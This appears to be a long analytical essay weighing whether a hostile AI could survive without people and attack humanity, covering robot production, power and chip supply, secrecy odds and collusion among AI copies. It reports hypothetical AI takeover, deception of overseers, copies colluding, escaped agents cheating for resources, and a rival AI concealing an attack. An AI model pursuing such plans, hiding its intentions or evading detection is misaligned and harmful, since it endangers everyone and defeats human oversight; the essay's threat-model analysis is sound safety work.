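One possibility is that an AI could kill most people and keep the rest at work. Cotra suggested that an AI civilization with millions of robots might need only thousands of humans. They could be unskilled, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, similarly described untrained workers doing construction jobs by following a superintelligence's instructions over their phones.

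Lee agreed that such a society was possible in principle but thought it would take tens of millions of people, and wasn't sure even that would be enough. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at a particular mine when a machine breaks down. These jobs are spread so widely that the workers could not all live in one place.

Even Lee's figure of fifty million people is only 0.6% of the world's population, so by headcount alone an AI could kill far more than 10% of humanity and still have enough workers. This is a serious gap in the dependence objection, which gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive but not necessarily most of them.

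The AI would have to spare the right fifty million people. A pathogen would infect lithography engineers along with everyone else, and protecting the chosen workers beforehand would make the plan easier to notice. The workers would also need farmers, doctors and truck drivers. Modern supply chains cope badly with much smaller shocks. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity, and in 2021 the disruption around it helped cause a chip shortage that stopped production at car factories on several continents. The survivors would also have just lost most of the people they knew, and a single angry technician can wreck a turbine. Mass killing would therefore be reckless for an AI that still needed tens of millions of workers.

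### Running a small part of the system

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it contains no attempt to think from the AI's point of view, and so omits "obvious partial mitigations". The commenter suggested imagining a person with the kind of influence that people might soon give to AI, such as the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to make it easier for an AI to keep running without humans.

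A finance chief could buy a solar farm with batteries, a warehouse of spare chips and some robots, and nobody would find the purchases very strange. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so a 10-kilowatt server would need 50 kilowatts of panels, plus batteries for the night and some extra power for cooling. A thousand servers would need about 50 megawatts of panels. Many existing solar farms are larger than that, and their panels can last for 25 years or more. According to National Geographic, a small automated grid with wind or solar power and storage could run by itself for days, weeks or "possibly even years".

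Una's estimate for the main grid also assumes that the control rooms are empty. An AI that had broken into the control systems could respond to many of the alarms itself, disconnect every customer except its own data centers, and split the grid into small islands so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. Una considered a similar case, in which human operators have some warning. In that case, coal plants have 45 to 60 days of fuel on hand, which they could stretch to six months or more by running at lower power, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year before refueling. The AI would still need some way to drive the bulldozers that move coal from the pile to the conveyor.

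With such preparations, the chips would not run out soon. *Extinction Attacks* says an AI would have only a few years before a large fraction of its hardware broke down beyond repair. That limit is too short for an AI that can run on a small fraction of its hardware. A thousand servers need 8,000 chips. Under the six-year estimate, more than sixty times that many would remain in the world after twenty years, though the AI would have to collect them.

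The new chips would not have to be as good as the old ones, either. Today's industry aims to make chips cheaply and in enormous numbers, but an AI with decades to spare could use slower methods that need fewer suppliers, such as drawing each circuit with an electron beam, which laboratories already do.

All this depends on the robots. They would have to collect chips, replace batteries, clear dust from the panels and repair one another, with no people to help when they met a fault they couldn't fix. Lee points out that a robot is of little use if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory. An AI running on a thousand servers could put a lot of computation into that problem, but it would still need a machine shop to make a new motor. To keep running after killing everyone, an AI would need its robots to learn to supply their own spare parts before they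 wore out. Today's robots almost certainly couldn't do this, and how soon better ones could depends on progress in robotics.

So the commenter is right that AI Impacts overstates some of the difficulties. Preparation could extend the AI's survival from days to years, perhaps decades, but the AI would still need physical labor.

### An AI that doesn't care, or gets it wrong

AI Impacts is unsure about the fourth premise, which concerns motives, because an AI without long-term goals might not mind shutting down. But AI Impacts adds that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual argument is that an AI would remove people to secure resources and power for the future.

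This reply doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is killing, only to one that kills as a means to something else. AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans murder others and then themselves, and a person who wanted the world to end could give an AI the same aim. The reply also doesn't apply if the AI could complete its goal within a week and then have no further use for electricity.

An AI that wanted to survive could also misjudge how much it still needed people. It might underestimate how much maintenance the grid needs, or trust a plan for repairing its robots that had worked only in simulation. It would discover the mistake when a transformer failed and no one was left to repair it.

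An AI could be capable of causing a catastrophe well before it could keep a power grid running, because releasing a dangerous pathogen or helping to start a nuclear war may be easier. Extinction is harder, since it requires hunting down the last survivors, and there it is fair to object that an AI foolish enough to overlook its own power supply could never outwit humanity.

*Extinction Attacks* gives the example of an AI that engineers a disease it expects to kill billions of people, but the disease kills 100 million. People would then probably hunt down every copy of the AI. That risk is a reason for a careful AI not to try, but if one did, 100 million people would still be dead. The essay also notes that nuclear strikes on every city would destroy most of the data centers, which would be a drawback for a careful AI but not for a suicidal one.

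### When the dependence ends

The AI Impacts argument is strong against the scenario it was written to answer, in which everyone dies at once, without warning, in a world much like today's. An AI that valued its future and understood its position would not attempt that in 2026. The AIs most likely to attack early are those that don't value their survival, misjudge what they need to keep running, or expect people to replace them soon.

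For the rest, needing people delays an attack but doesn't make an eventual one less likely. The protection weakens each time a company automates a mine, a power station or a chip factory. *Extinction Attacks* proposes slowing this down by keeping human labor in the AI supply chain and connecting data centers to national grids instead of giving them their own power plants. Companies have commercial reasons to do the opposite, since automation saves money and a private gas plant can be ready years before a grid connection. Once machines could do all the work, an AI would no longer need people to keep it running, so it would lose this reason to spare them.

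An AI's dependence on people also makes its good behavior harder to interpret. A patient hostile AI has the same reason to be helpful as a friendly one while it needs people, so years of reliable service would be weak evidence about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

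## How soon could machines do the physical work that people do?

AI will depend on people until machines can run the whole supply chain behind it. In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a debate between Cotra and Lee about when that will happen. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

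Their test is whether AI could keep itself running and growing if a plague killed every human being. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence explains that knowing how to do the work is not enough, because an AI that could run a power plant might still lose its electricity if people had kept that job for themselves and it had too few robots to take over. According to the newsletter, Cotra expects AI to pass the test by early 2036 and thinks this might happen within five years, so even Cotra treats self-sufficiency by 2030 as possible but not likely.

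Lee's doubts come from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee can't think of any major breakthrough they needed. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard. Lee expects humanoid robots to follow the same pattern. He thinks that even after somebody builds one with all of a person's physical abilities, making 100 million or a billion of them would take another 10 to 20 years.

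### Minds or bodies?

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is bad. If so, better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee wouldn't be surprised if the AI were ready within ten years, but he doubts the bodies will be. Robots dance well because dancing is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, which the human hand applies with the help of many touch sensors.

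The roboticist Rodney Brooks has gone further, arguing that engineers have no sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they have nothing to train a robot on, according to a summary by the debate's moderator, Clara Collier. Collier also gave the usual reply, which is that self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that can't do everything a human eye does, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

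Engineers are working on ways to collect the missing data. *Import AI 480* (Clark, 2026) describes Tactus, a knitted glove from Meta that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object hides it from the camera. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear such gloves so that it could direct their work while learning from it. The glove weakens Brooks's argument about training data, though a robot would still need a hand that could use the data.

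We can partly separate the limits of a machine's mind from those of its body by looking at machines that people control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that human operators have handled radioactive material with remote arms since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through them. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A good mind can evidently do a lot with a poor hand, which supports Cotra's view. But the remote arms still depend on people to clean, calibrate and repair them.

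### Robots that wear out

Lee worries at least as much about durability as about dexterity. He says a million-dollar prototype runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years and heals when cut.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that failed for good after one week would have done only about $5,000 worth of work, so nobody would buy it. An AI in a world without people couldn't sustain a fleet of such robots, because each robot has to do more work in its lifetime than it takes to build the next one, including mining the materials and making the parts. Repairs would reduce the work needed for replacements, but only if other robots could do them.

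A humanoid robot made by Figure loaded more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant in over 1,250 hours of running time, according to *2030 human robot coexistence economic model*. That is about seven months of full-time work for a person, all of it on one repetitive job. In December 2026, *The global humanoid robot index*, from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, credited another company, RoboForce, with a 99.9% success rate. At one task a minute, a robot with that rate would still fail about every 17 hours, and somebody would have to deal with the failure.

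### The last 1% of the work

For most jobs, Lee expects companies to prefer simple robots fixed to the factory floor, with a person to carry parts over and fix breakdowns. Machines might then do 95% to 99% of the work while people remained essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn to do the remaining work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. The comparison gives Cotra's view some support, but it is loose because those models learned from internet text, and there is no comparable record of physical work.

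Binder thinks the last few tasks that machines couldn't do would hardly slow growth. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI would be self-sufficient, because an economy that had grown 20-fold this way would still need as many people as before and would stop without them.

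Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to sustain the world's AI, and Lee agrees. If the number is 50 million and machines take over 99% of the work, 500,000 people would still be needed. If the AI population then grew 100-fold without further automation, it would again need 50 million. Cotra wants researchers to track this number because a fall to thousands or hundreds would change what an AI needed to take over. Nobody could secretly recruit 50 million people, but a few thousand might include enough who would defect willingly or could be coerced by the AI.

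Lee doesn't expect the number to fall that far for a long time. But he thinks an AI could in theory run a society of willing humans a decade or more before robots could replace them.

Lee isn't sure that training AI to replace experienced technicians in chip plants would be as profitable as Cotra expects. He suspects that the plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to deal with faults, so replacing them would save wages without making the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies already want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can supply and the United States lacks trained staff for new factories. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but thinks the hard part might be transferring expertise that nobody has written down. Neither claims to know how much of a chip plant's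 work people still do.

### Twenty million robots

The debate started from a rough figure of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and production has already passed that. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

Other counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint's figure was 22,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also reports an estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from China alone. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's total at more than 40,000. All the counts show very fast growth, with Counterpoint's figure nearly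 four times as high as a year earlier.

Few of these robots do the work that keeps an AI running. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, over 60% went to entertainment, research and education, and about 19% to guiding visitors and customers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that manufacturers can now build humanoids in quantity but have not yet shown that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to justify it.

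If the robots became useful, production could grow quickly. Factories that made 10,000 in the first year and doubled output every year would be making about 10 million a year after ten doublings, and would have built about 20 million in all. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of those would still be working. The table shows how long it would take to have 20 million working robots under different assumptions.

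| Output doubles every | Each robot lasts | Years of production needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | many years | 11 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 12 |
| 1 year | 1 week | 18 |
| 2 years | many years | 20 |
| 3 years | many years | 27 |

The timeline depends most on how fast output doubles. Doubling every two years instead of every year adds nine years, whereas cutting a robot's life from many years to one adds only one. Durability becomes comparably important only if robots break within weeks. The starting number matters less than the doubling time, since beginning with 50,000 robots instead of 10,000 saves little more than two doublings.

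Output of robots of all kinds doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Humanoid production is currently growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Production would reach that limit after a little over three doublings from its 2026 level. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit over time, but new factories would have to open first.

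### The case for a much faster build-out

Robot factories still need human workers, and some researchers think growth could become far faster once the factories can run without them. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then build more robot factories, doubling about once a year. Finally, tiny machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

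Binder reached a similar figure for robot factories from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from every other in 2017. Suppose, for illustration, that machinery worth $100 makes $90 of goods a year, and $10 of that replaces worn-out machines. People now consume most of the remaining $80, partly because extra machines would have nobody to operate them. If robots could operate them, all $80 could go into new machinery, and the stock would nearly double in a year. Binder's actual calculation gives a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years after allowing for construction time.

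This calculation assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do, and that it could also operate robots well enough to replace human labor. Lee disputes the second assumption. A table of 402 industries can also hide narrow bottlenecks, such as the single company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

The *AI 2027* scenario describes a faster buildup. According to Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, the scenario's factories make a million robots a month by mid-2028, including specialized factory equipment, and its robot economy doubles in about a year and then faster. The world now installs roughly half a million industrial robots a year, not counting humanoids. To reach a million a month by mid-2028, combined output of industrial robots and humanoids would need to double about every five months from the autumn of 2026.

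Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, rejects this build-out, which the scenario requires for AI to kill humanity in 2030. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could surpass people, but thinks such scenarios explain the computer science at length and rush through the physical part. In Kaveh's view, they treat the physical world as something a superintelligence could hack like a computer, duplicating global supply chains overnight. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material across the globe to build a machine civilization would take a long time, however clever the planner.

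People who make hardware tend to agree. George Hotz, whose company sells a device about as complex as a phone, argues in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that the speed of human thought usually isn't what causes delays. He writes that suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven. Shipping by sea from China takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months.

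The robots themselves would add little freight. Car makers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year at about 1.5 tonnes each, so 12 million robots weighing 70 kilograms each would use less than 1% as much material. An economy could also still double every year with delays of three weeks or three months. Building the mines, chip plants and power stations where the robots would work would require more freight and take longer.

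Binder's own model supports Kaveh's claim about 2030. In the model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after capable AI arrives, and two more to double again. If such an AI arrived at the start of 2028, the first doubling would come around 2032. Eight doublings, enough for waste heat to warm the planet dangerously, would take about 12 years even if each one after the second took only a year. Growth could be faster in *AI 2027* because its superintelligence also invents better technology, which Binder leaves out. But new designs need new factories too, so a machine economy that pushes humanity aside by 2030 looks very unlikely. Kaveh's "probably ever" is much harder to defend, because slow construction only delays the doublings, and many could still happen within a few decades.

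An AI could also become self-sufficient without first building a civilization. Clark discusses a 2016 paper by NASA researchers about starting an industry on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of machinery. Robots there would first make simple things such as gases, crude metals and solar cells, then use them to make better machines. The industry would need electronics from Earth until its sixth generation of equipment, and the researchers expected the process to take a few decades. A small start is therefore conceivable, but this plan's timetable is closer to Lee's than to Cotra's.

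### Machines smaller than robots

AI systems might become self-sufficient through small, partly biological machines rather than robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced such machines, which would copy themselves. Planned Obsolescence suggests that the machines might resemble bacteria and replicate within hours from common elements like carbon and oxygen.

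Bacteria show that something so small can copy itself, but it doesn't follow that anyone could design something that size to build computers or power them. If such a machine existed, growth would be almost no obstacle, because one gram that doubled every day would become about a million tonnes in 40 days. Nearly all the time would go into inventing the machine, so the figures on factories and gears don't help to predict when this could happen.

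Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably work something out, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Aircraft surpass birds in some ways, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently call the chance very low. They disagree about how quickly an AI far beyond the best human scientists could discover radically new technology, and no past case settles this. For the next few years, this route deserves a small probability because the laboratory work would take time.

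### Robots that people have already bought

An AI would not have to build its own robots if it could take over other people's. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update might put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. They count self-driving vehicles and drones as well as household and business robots. An attacker that found a flaw common to many of them could send them all instructions at once. This is a real concern for humanoids because two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about three-quarters of the world total in the first half of 2026.

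If Cotra is right that most robots lack only better minds, customers are already buying bodies that an AI could hijack. But hijacked robots would be better at wrecking things than at keeping an AI running. A delivery drone can crash into a fuel tank but can't repair a transformer, and most humanoids would soon need charging. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over much of the maintenance work before an attack, there might be too few trained people left to repair the damage.

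### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would follow the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoids produced, and how well general-purpose robots cope with small changes in their surroundings. If robots stopped getting better at coping with such changes, she would expect the robot route to take longer. She would also expect machines of any kind to take over more of the work in chip plants and power stations.

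Lee treats humanoids as the early warning, and would watch their number, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people will keep an essential role. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even if they had poor hands, would be a sign that he was wrong, because cheap and reliable robots could do a great deal if engineers put bigger knobs on other machines.

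Robot production in 2026 is some evidence against Lee's view by this standard, and he should probably move somewhat toward Cotra's. The evidence isn't strong yet, because most of the new robots perform, teach or greet visitors, and there is little sign that they have become cheap to maintain. Cotra most wants someone to count the people, machines and power plants that AI now needs, and to work out how many of those people could die without affecting AI. Nobody has done this yet, so the figure of "tens of millions" is still a guess.

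## Could an AI attack the whole world without being noticed first?

An AI with enough robots, or enough people working for it, would still have to prepare an attack before anyone stopped it. *AI 2027* describes an attack in which a superintelligence that already dominates the world economy secretly spreads a biological weapon in 2030. Most people die within hours, and drones then kill the survivors.

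Kaveh chose to criticize this scenario because many recent predictions of extinction draw on it. Kaveh argues that an undetected, coordinated worldwide operation "presupposes impossible logistics". Although a hacker can reach every country from one room, a physical attack needs materials, vehicles and storage in many countries at once, and any of these could make a customs officer, a supplier or a neighbor suspicious.

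The Soviet Union tried something similar on a much smaller scale in 1962, when it secretly shipped nuclear missiles and about 40,000 troops to Cuba. It hid the shipments well, and American analysts badly underestimated the number of troops. But a spy plane photographed the missile sites in October, before the missiles were ready to fire. Even so, American officials learned only decades later that warheads for short-range nuclear weapons had already reached the island.

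The AI in the scenario needs less secrecy than the Soviet Union did, because it builds most things openly. Governments welcome its factories, investors put in trillions of dollars, and by 2030 it controls the politicians and media who might have objected. It hides only its intentions and the weapon. Kaveh's objection is therefore strongest against a surprise attack on a world like today's in 2026, in which no AI controls governments or the media.

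### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that the plan stays hidden is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If each step has only a 1% chance of exposing it, that rises to about 61%.

| Steps in the plan | 5% risk at each step | 1% risk at each step | 0.1% risk at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
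| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

Whether an AI could attack the whole world without being noticed first depends almost entirely on how many steps the plan needs and how likely each step is to be detected, and nobody knows these numbers. A plan with 50 steps has an even chance of staying secret if the risk of detection at each step is about 1.4%.

The steps probably aren't independent, either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the authorities are competent and catch each step 10% of the time, and a 50% chance that they notice nothing. The average chance of detection at each step is still 5%, but the plan now stays hidden about 50% of the time instead of 8%. Adding more steps would hardly lower that figure, because authorities who notice nothing would miss those steps too.

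Dependence between steps can also make secrecy harder. An odd purchase or an unexplained accident makes investigators look more closely at whatever happens next, and clues that mean little separately may together reveal the plan. If the risk of detection starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each step, a 50-step plan has about a 5% chance of staying hidden, compared with 61% if the risk stays at 1%.

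Discovering a plan doesn't stop it unless people act. If a plan has an 8% chance of staying hidden, and people who discover it stop it half the time, it goes ahead about 54% of the time (8% + 92% × 50%).

In *AI 2027*, people discover the problem more than two and a half years before the attack. A weaker AI that monitors a stronger one finds signs that the stronger AI is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower leaks the story to the *New York Times* in October 2027, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using the stronger AI.

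It is believable that an AI could prepare a worldwide attack without being noticed. In June 1994 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was gravely ill from the gas. Nine months later the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. By contrast, President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba six days after seeing photographs of Soviet missile sites there, which showed both what the threat was and who was behind it. Warnings about an AI could easily be misunderstood, like the Matsumoto attack, especially if the AI's developer had a commercial reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

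### Can anyone plan that far ahead?

Even an undiscovered plan can go wrong. In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025), Timothy B. Lee reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thought it contained an argument against itself. Early in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot reliably control AI because they grow it through training instead of designing it. They compare this to evolution, which produced the peacock's long tail but might have produced something quite different from nearly the same start. In such cases, they write, "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are".

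Yet the same book includes a guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design its own life forms. Lee sees a tension here, because he thinks that living things, wars and elections are also too complicated for anyone to predict fully, so even a superintelligence would have to try things and would sometimes be wrong. Chess is a poor guide to such problems because its rules are simple and both players can see the whole board. Generals, for example, don't know everything about the enemy, and battles regularly surprise them.

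Lee adds that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but less brilliant politicians stayed in charge because governments controlled the factories and armies. The comparison is somewhat unfair because neither man tried to seize power, though both would have found it very hard.

A commenter on Understanding AI replied that people can control an unstable system without predicting it far ahead. The plasma in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but engineers hold it in place with fast corrections. An AI that reacted much faster than people might similarly manage a conflict it could not foresee. Another commenter pointed out that an AI would need much better predictions than ours, but not perfect ones.

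These are good replies, but the engineers already have sensors and magnets all around the plasma. An AI would need similar control over the world before it could correct events as they happened. Even then, a sudden attack would leave little time for corrections, because if a weapon failed in half the world's cities, everyone in those cities would know about the attack. An AI that gained power gradually could make many small corrections, so Lee's argument is weaker against that scenario.

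### New weapons need tests

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for treating understanding the world and acting on it as one ability. The difference matters most for new weapons. If designers have to test a weapon to find out whether it works, they need time and equipment, and somebody may see the test.

In July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists exploded an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert because they weren't sure the design would work. People saw the flash more than 100 miles away. The army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up, which satisfied most readers, but Soviet spies inside the project had already reported on the bomb. A visible test is therefore most likely to reveal a weapon if some government is already looking for it.

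However, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a simpler design than the one tested at Trinity, and its makers were confident enough in it to use it without a full test. A superintelligence might be confident about more designs than human engineers are, and so need fewer tests. Lee and Yudkowsky disagree about how many fewer.

AI already helps with some design work in biology. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to recent research in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defense while there is still time to build them. Those scientists still worked in laboratories, and AI may reduce design time without removing the need to make and test the result. That need doesn't protect anyone from existing weapons, which governments have already tested thoroughly.

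### Defenses can improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different criticism in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, one AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes, even though cancer and aging are cured by 2029. Buterin argues that if medicine advances that quickly, people should also be much better at protecting themselves from disease. He also argues that an AI strong enough to cover fields with factories by 2030 would have a slightly weaker rival that could install sensors and air filters.

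He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20. In a population with no immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would die out. With only a 10-fold cut, each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and measles would keep spreading. His figures are rough guesses, and the one for testing depends on infected people quickly isolating themselves.

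Buterin also expects sensors that could recognize unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which would make it much harder for a disease to spread around the world undetected. He doesn't claim that people would survive such an attack unharmed, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure would deter an already powerful AI, because it would have a lot to lose.

These defenses would work only if local authorities outside the attacker's control were in charge of physical security, the attacker couldn't disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking them, and it didn't control information so completely that nobody tried to defend themselves. Many pessimists see no hope of meeting the last two conditions. Buterin answers that a superintelligence should be able to help programmers write secure software, and that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't manage this, we should doubt that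 superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario supposes. To counter manipulation, he wants people, especially officials, to have their own AI advisers.

In *AI 2027*, the first and third conditions have already failed by the time of the attack, so the disagreement is about whether one AI pulls far ahead of all the others in the years before it. Buterin accepts that defense is unrealistic if that happens, so he wants the technology to spread more widely. Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse it.

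He concedes that many of these measures could not realistically be in place soon, and he supports slowing down superintelligence to give people time. Kaveh's point that the physical world is slow also applies to defenders, who have to install the filters and sensors in millions of buildings, though they can at least work openly.

### Strength in numbers

An AI attack might not require a brilliant secret plan. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He sets aside the question of why they would want to.

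Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His calculation uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that this AI arrives around 2036. That many copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, increasing their number to billions.

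The number is plausible for the 2030s but high for today. At eight H100s a copy, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could run about 1.9 million copies. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, so if each did the work of 100 people, together they would match about 190 million workers. But that would take every AI chip in the world, and those chips belong to rival companies and are already in use serving customers.

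Karnofsky asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet. We would surely be worried. But the comparison understates how vulnerable the AIs would be, since we couldn't turn off the electricity on another planet. Karnofsky recognizes this problem and says the AIs would need a secure base, which human allies might provide. A base large enough for an army of AIs would be hard to hide.

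His scenario also changes some of the arithmetic about secrecy. Companies would put AIs to work throughout the economy because it was profitable, and the AIs would mostly behave until they had a good chance of winning. Most of their preparations would be ordinary business, so few would have to be secret. If only 5 of the 50 steps carried a 5% risk of exposure and the other 45 carried none, the plan would stay hidden about 77% of the time. A skeptic can reply that ordinary business also faces auditors, tax inspectors and competitors, and that acquiring weapons doesn't look ordinary. But inspectors looking for fraud could check every invoice and still have no reason to suspect a takeover.

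### Would the copies keep a secret?

Human conspiracies often leak because the conspirators want different things, and one of them may talk for a reward or out of fear. Copies of one AI model have the same training and may well have the same goals, so they could trust each other much more easily. If one copy is willing to take part, most of the others probably are too.

The similarity between copies of an AI also helps the people investigating them. A developer can test one copy thousands of times and learn something about all the rest. If copies would confess under certain conditions, the developer needs to find those conditions only once. And if one copy can tell whether another is trustworthy, people may be able to use the same method to check both.

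Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that AI agents can organize themselves. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents that broke loose at OpenAI cooperated in large groups to cheat on tasks and obtain resources. They debated, chose leaders and made sacrifices for one another. The post comes from people who campaign against superintelligence, and the word it borrows for these groups, "civilizations", is rather grand. But the agents evidently didn't need a human to organize them, though they weren't very good at keeping secrets, since investigators could later describe what they had discussed.

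AI teams can also do difficult work when people direct them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents under one researcher wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but no complete version had been checked by a computer until Anthropic published this one in September 2026. The result counts against the idea that large teams of AIs would quickly fall into confusion, at least when a person directs them.

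Agents' success at writing formal proofs is much weaker evidence about their ability to carry out an attack, because a computer can check every line of such a proof automatically. An agent that gets a step right only one time in ten, with each try independent, has about a 99.5% chance of getting it right within 50 tries (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Failed tries use little electricity and alert nobody. The agents also don't need to trust each other, because the checker rejects bad work no matter who wrote it.

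A failed try in the physical world can use up materials, take weeks and attract attention. Fifty tries might make success almost certain in mathematics, but if each try at part of an attack had a 5% chance of exposing the plan, somebody would probably discover it first. No program can confirm in advance that a worldwide attack will work, either. Agents can check the parts that run on computers, but not how billions of frightened people and their governments will react.

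### Would rival AIs take our side?

Franzen expects that people would have "other comparably powerful, human-aligned AIs" to help them fight back. Lee compares this to chess, where a person playing alone against a computer will lose, but a person following the advice of a copy of the same program has about an even chance. He thinks the important question is whether the best AI will be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months.

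Whether a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress doubles in speed, a two-month lag equals four months of progress at the old rate. In *AI 2027*, where AI eventually speeds up research 50-fold, the same lag would equal more than eight years of progress at the old rate. Lee's argument is fairly strong if progress only doubles in speed, but very weak if it speeds up 50-fold.

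A rival AI that notices an attack will protect people only if it wants to. Cold Takes argues that a balance of power among AIs won't protect people if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together. In *AI 2027*, the main Chinese AI realizes what the American one is doing, but makes a deal with it instead of warning anybody. Human rivals have made similar deals. In the late 18th century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but they divided Poland among themselves in three stages, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state.

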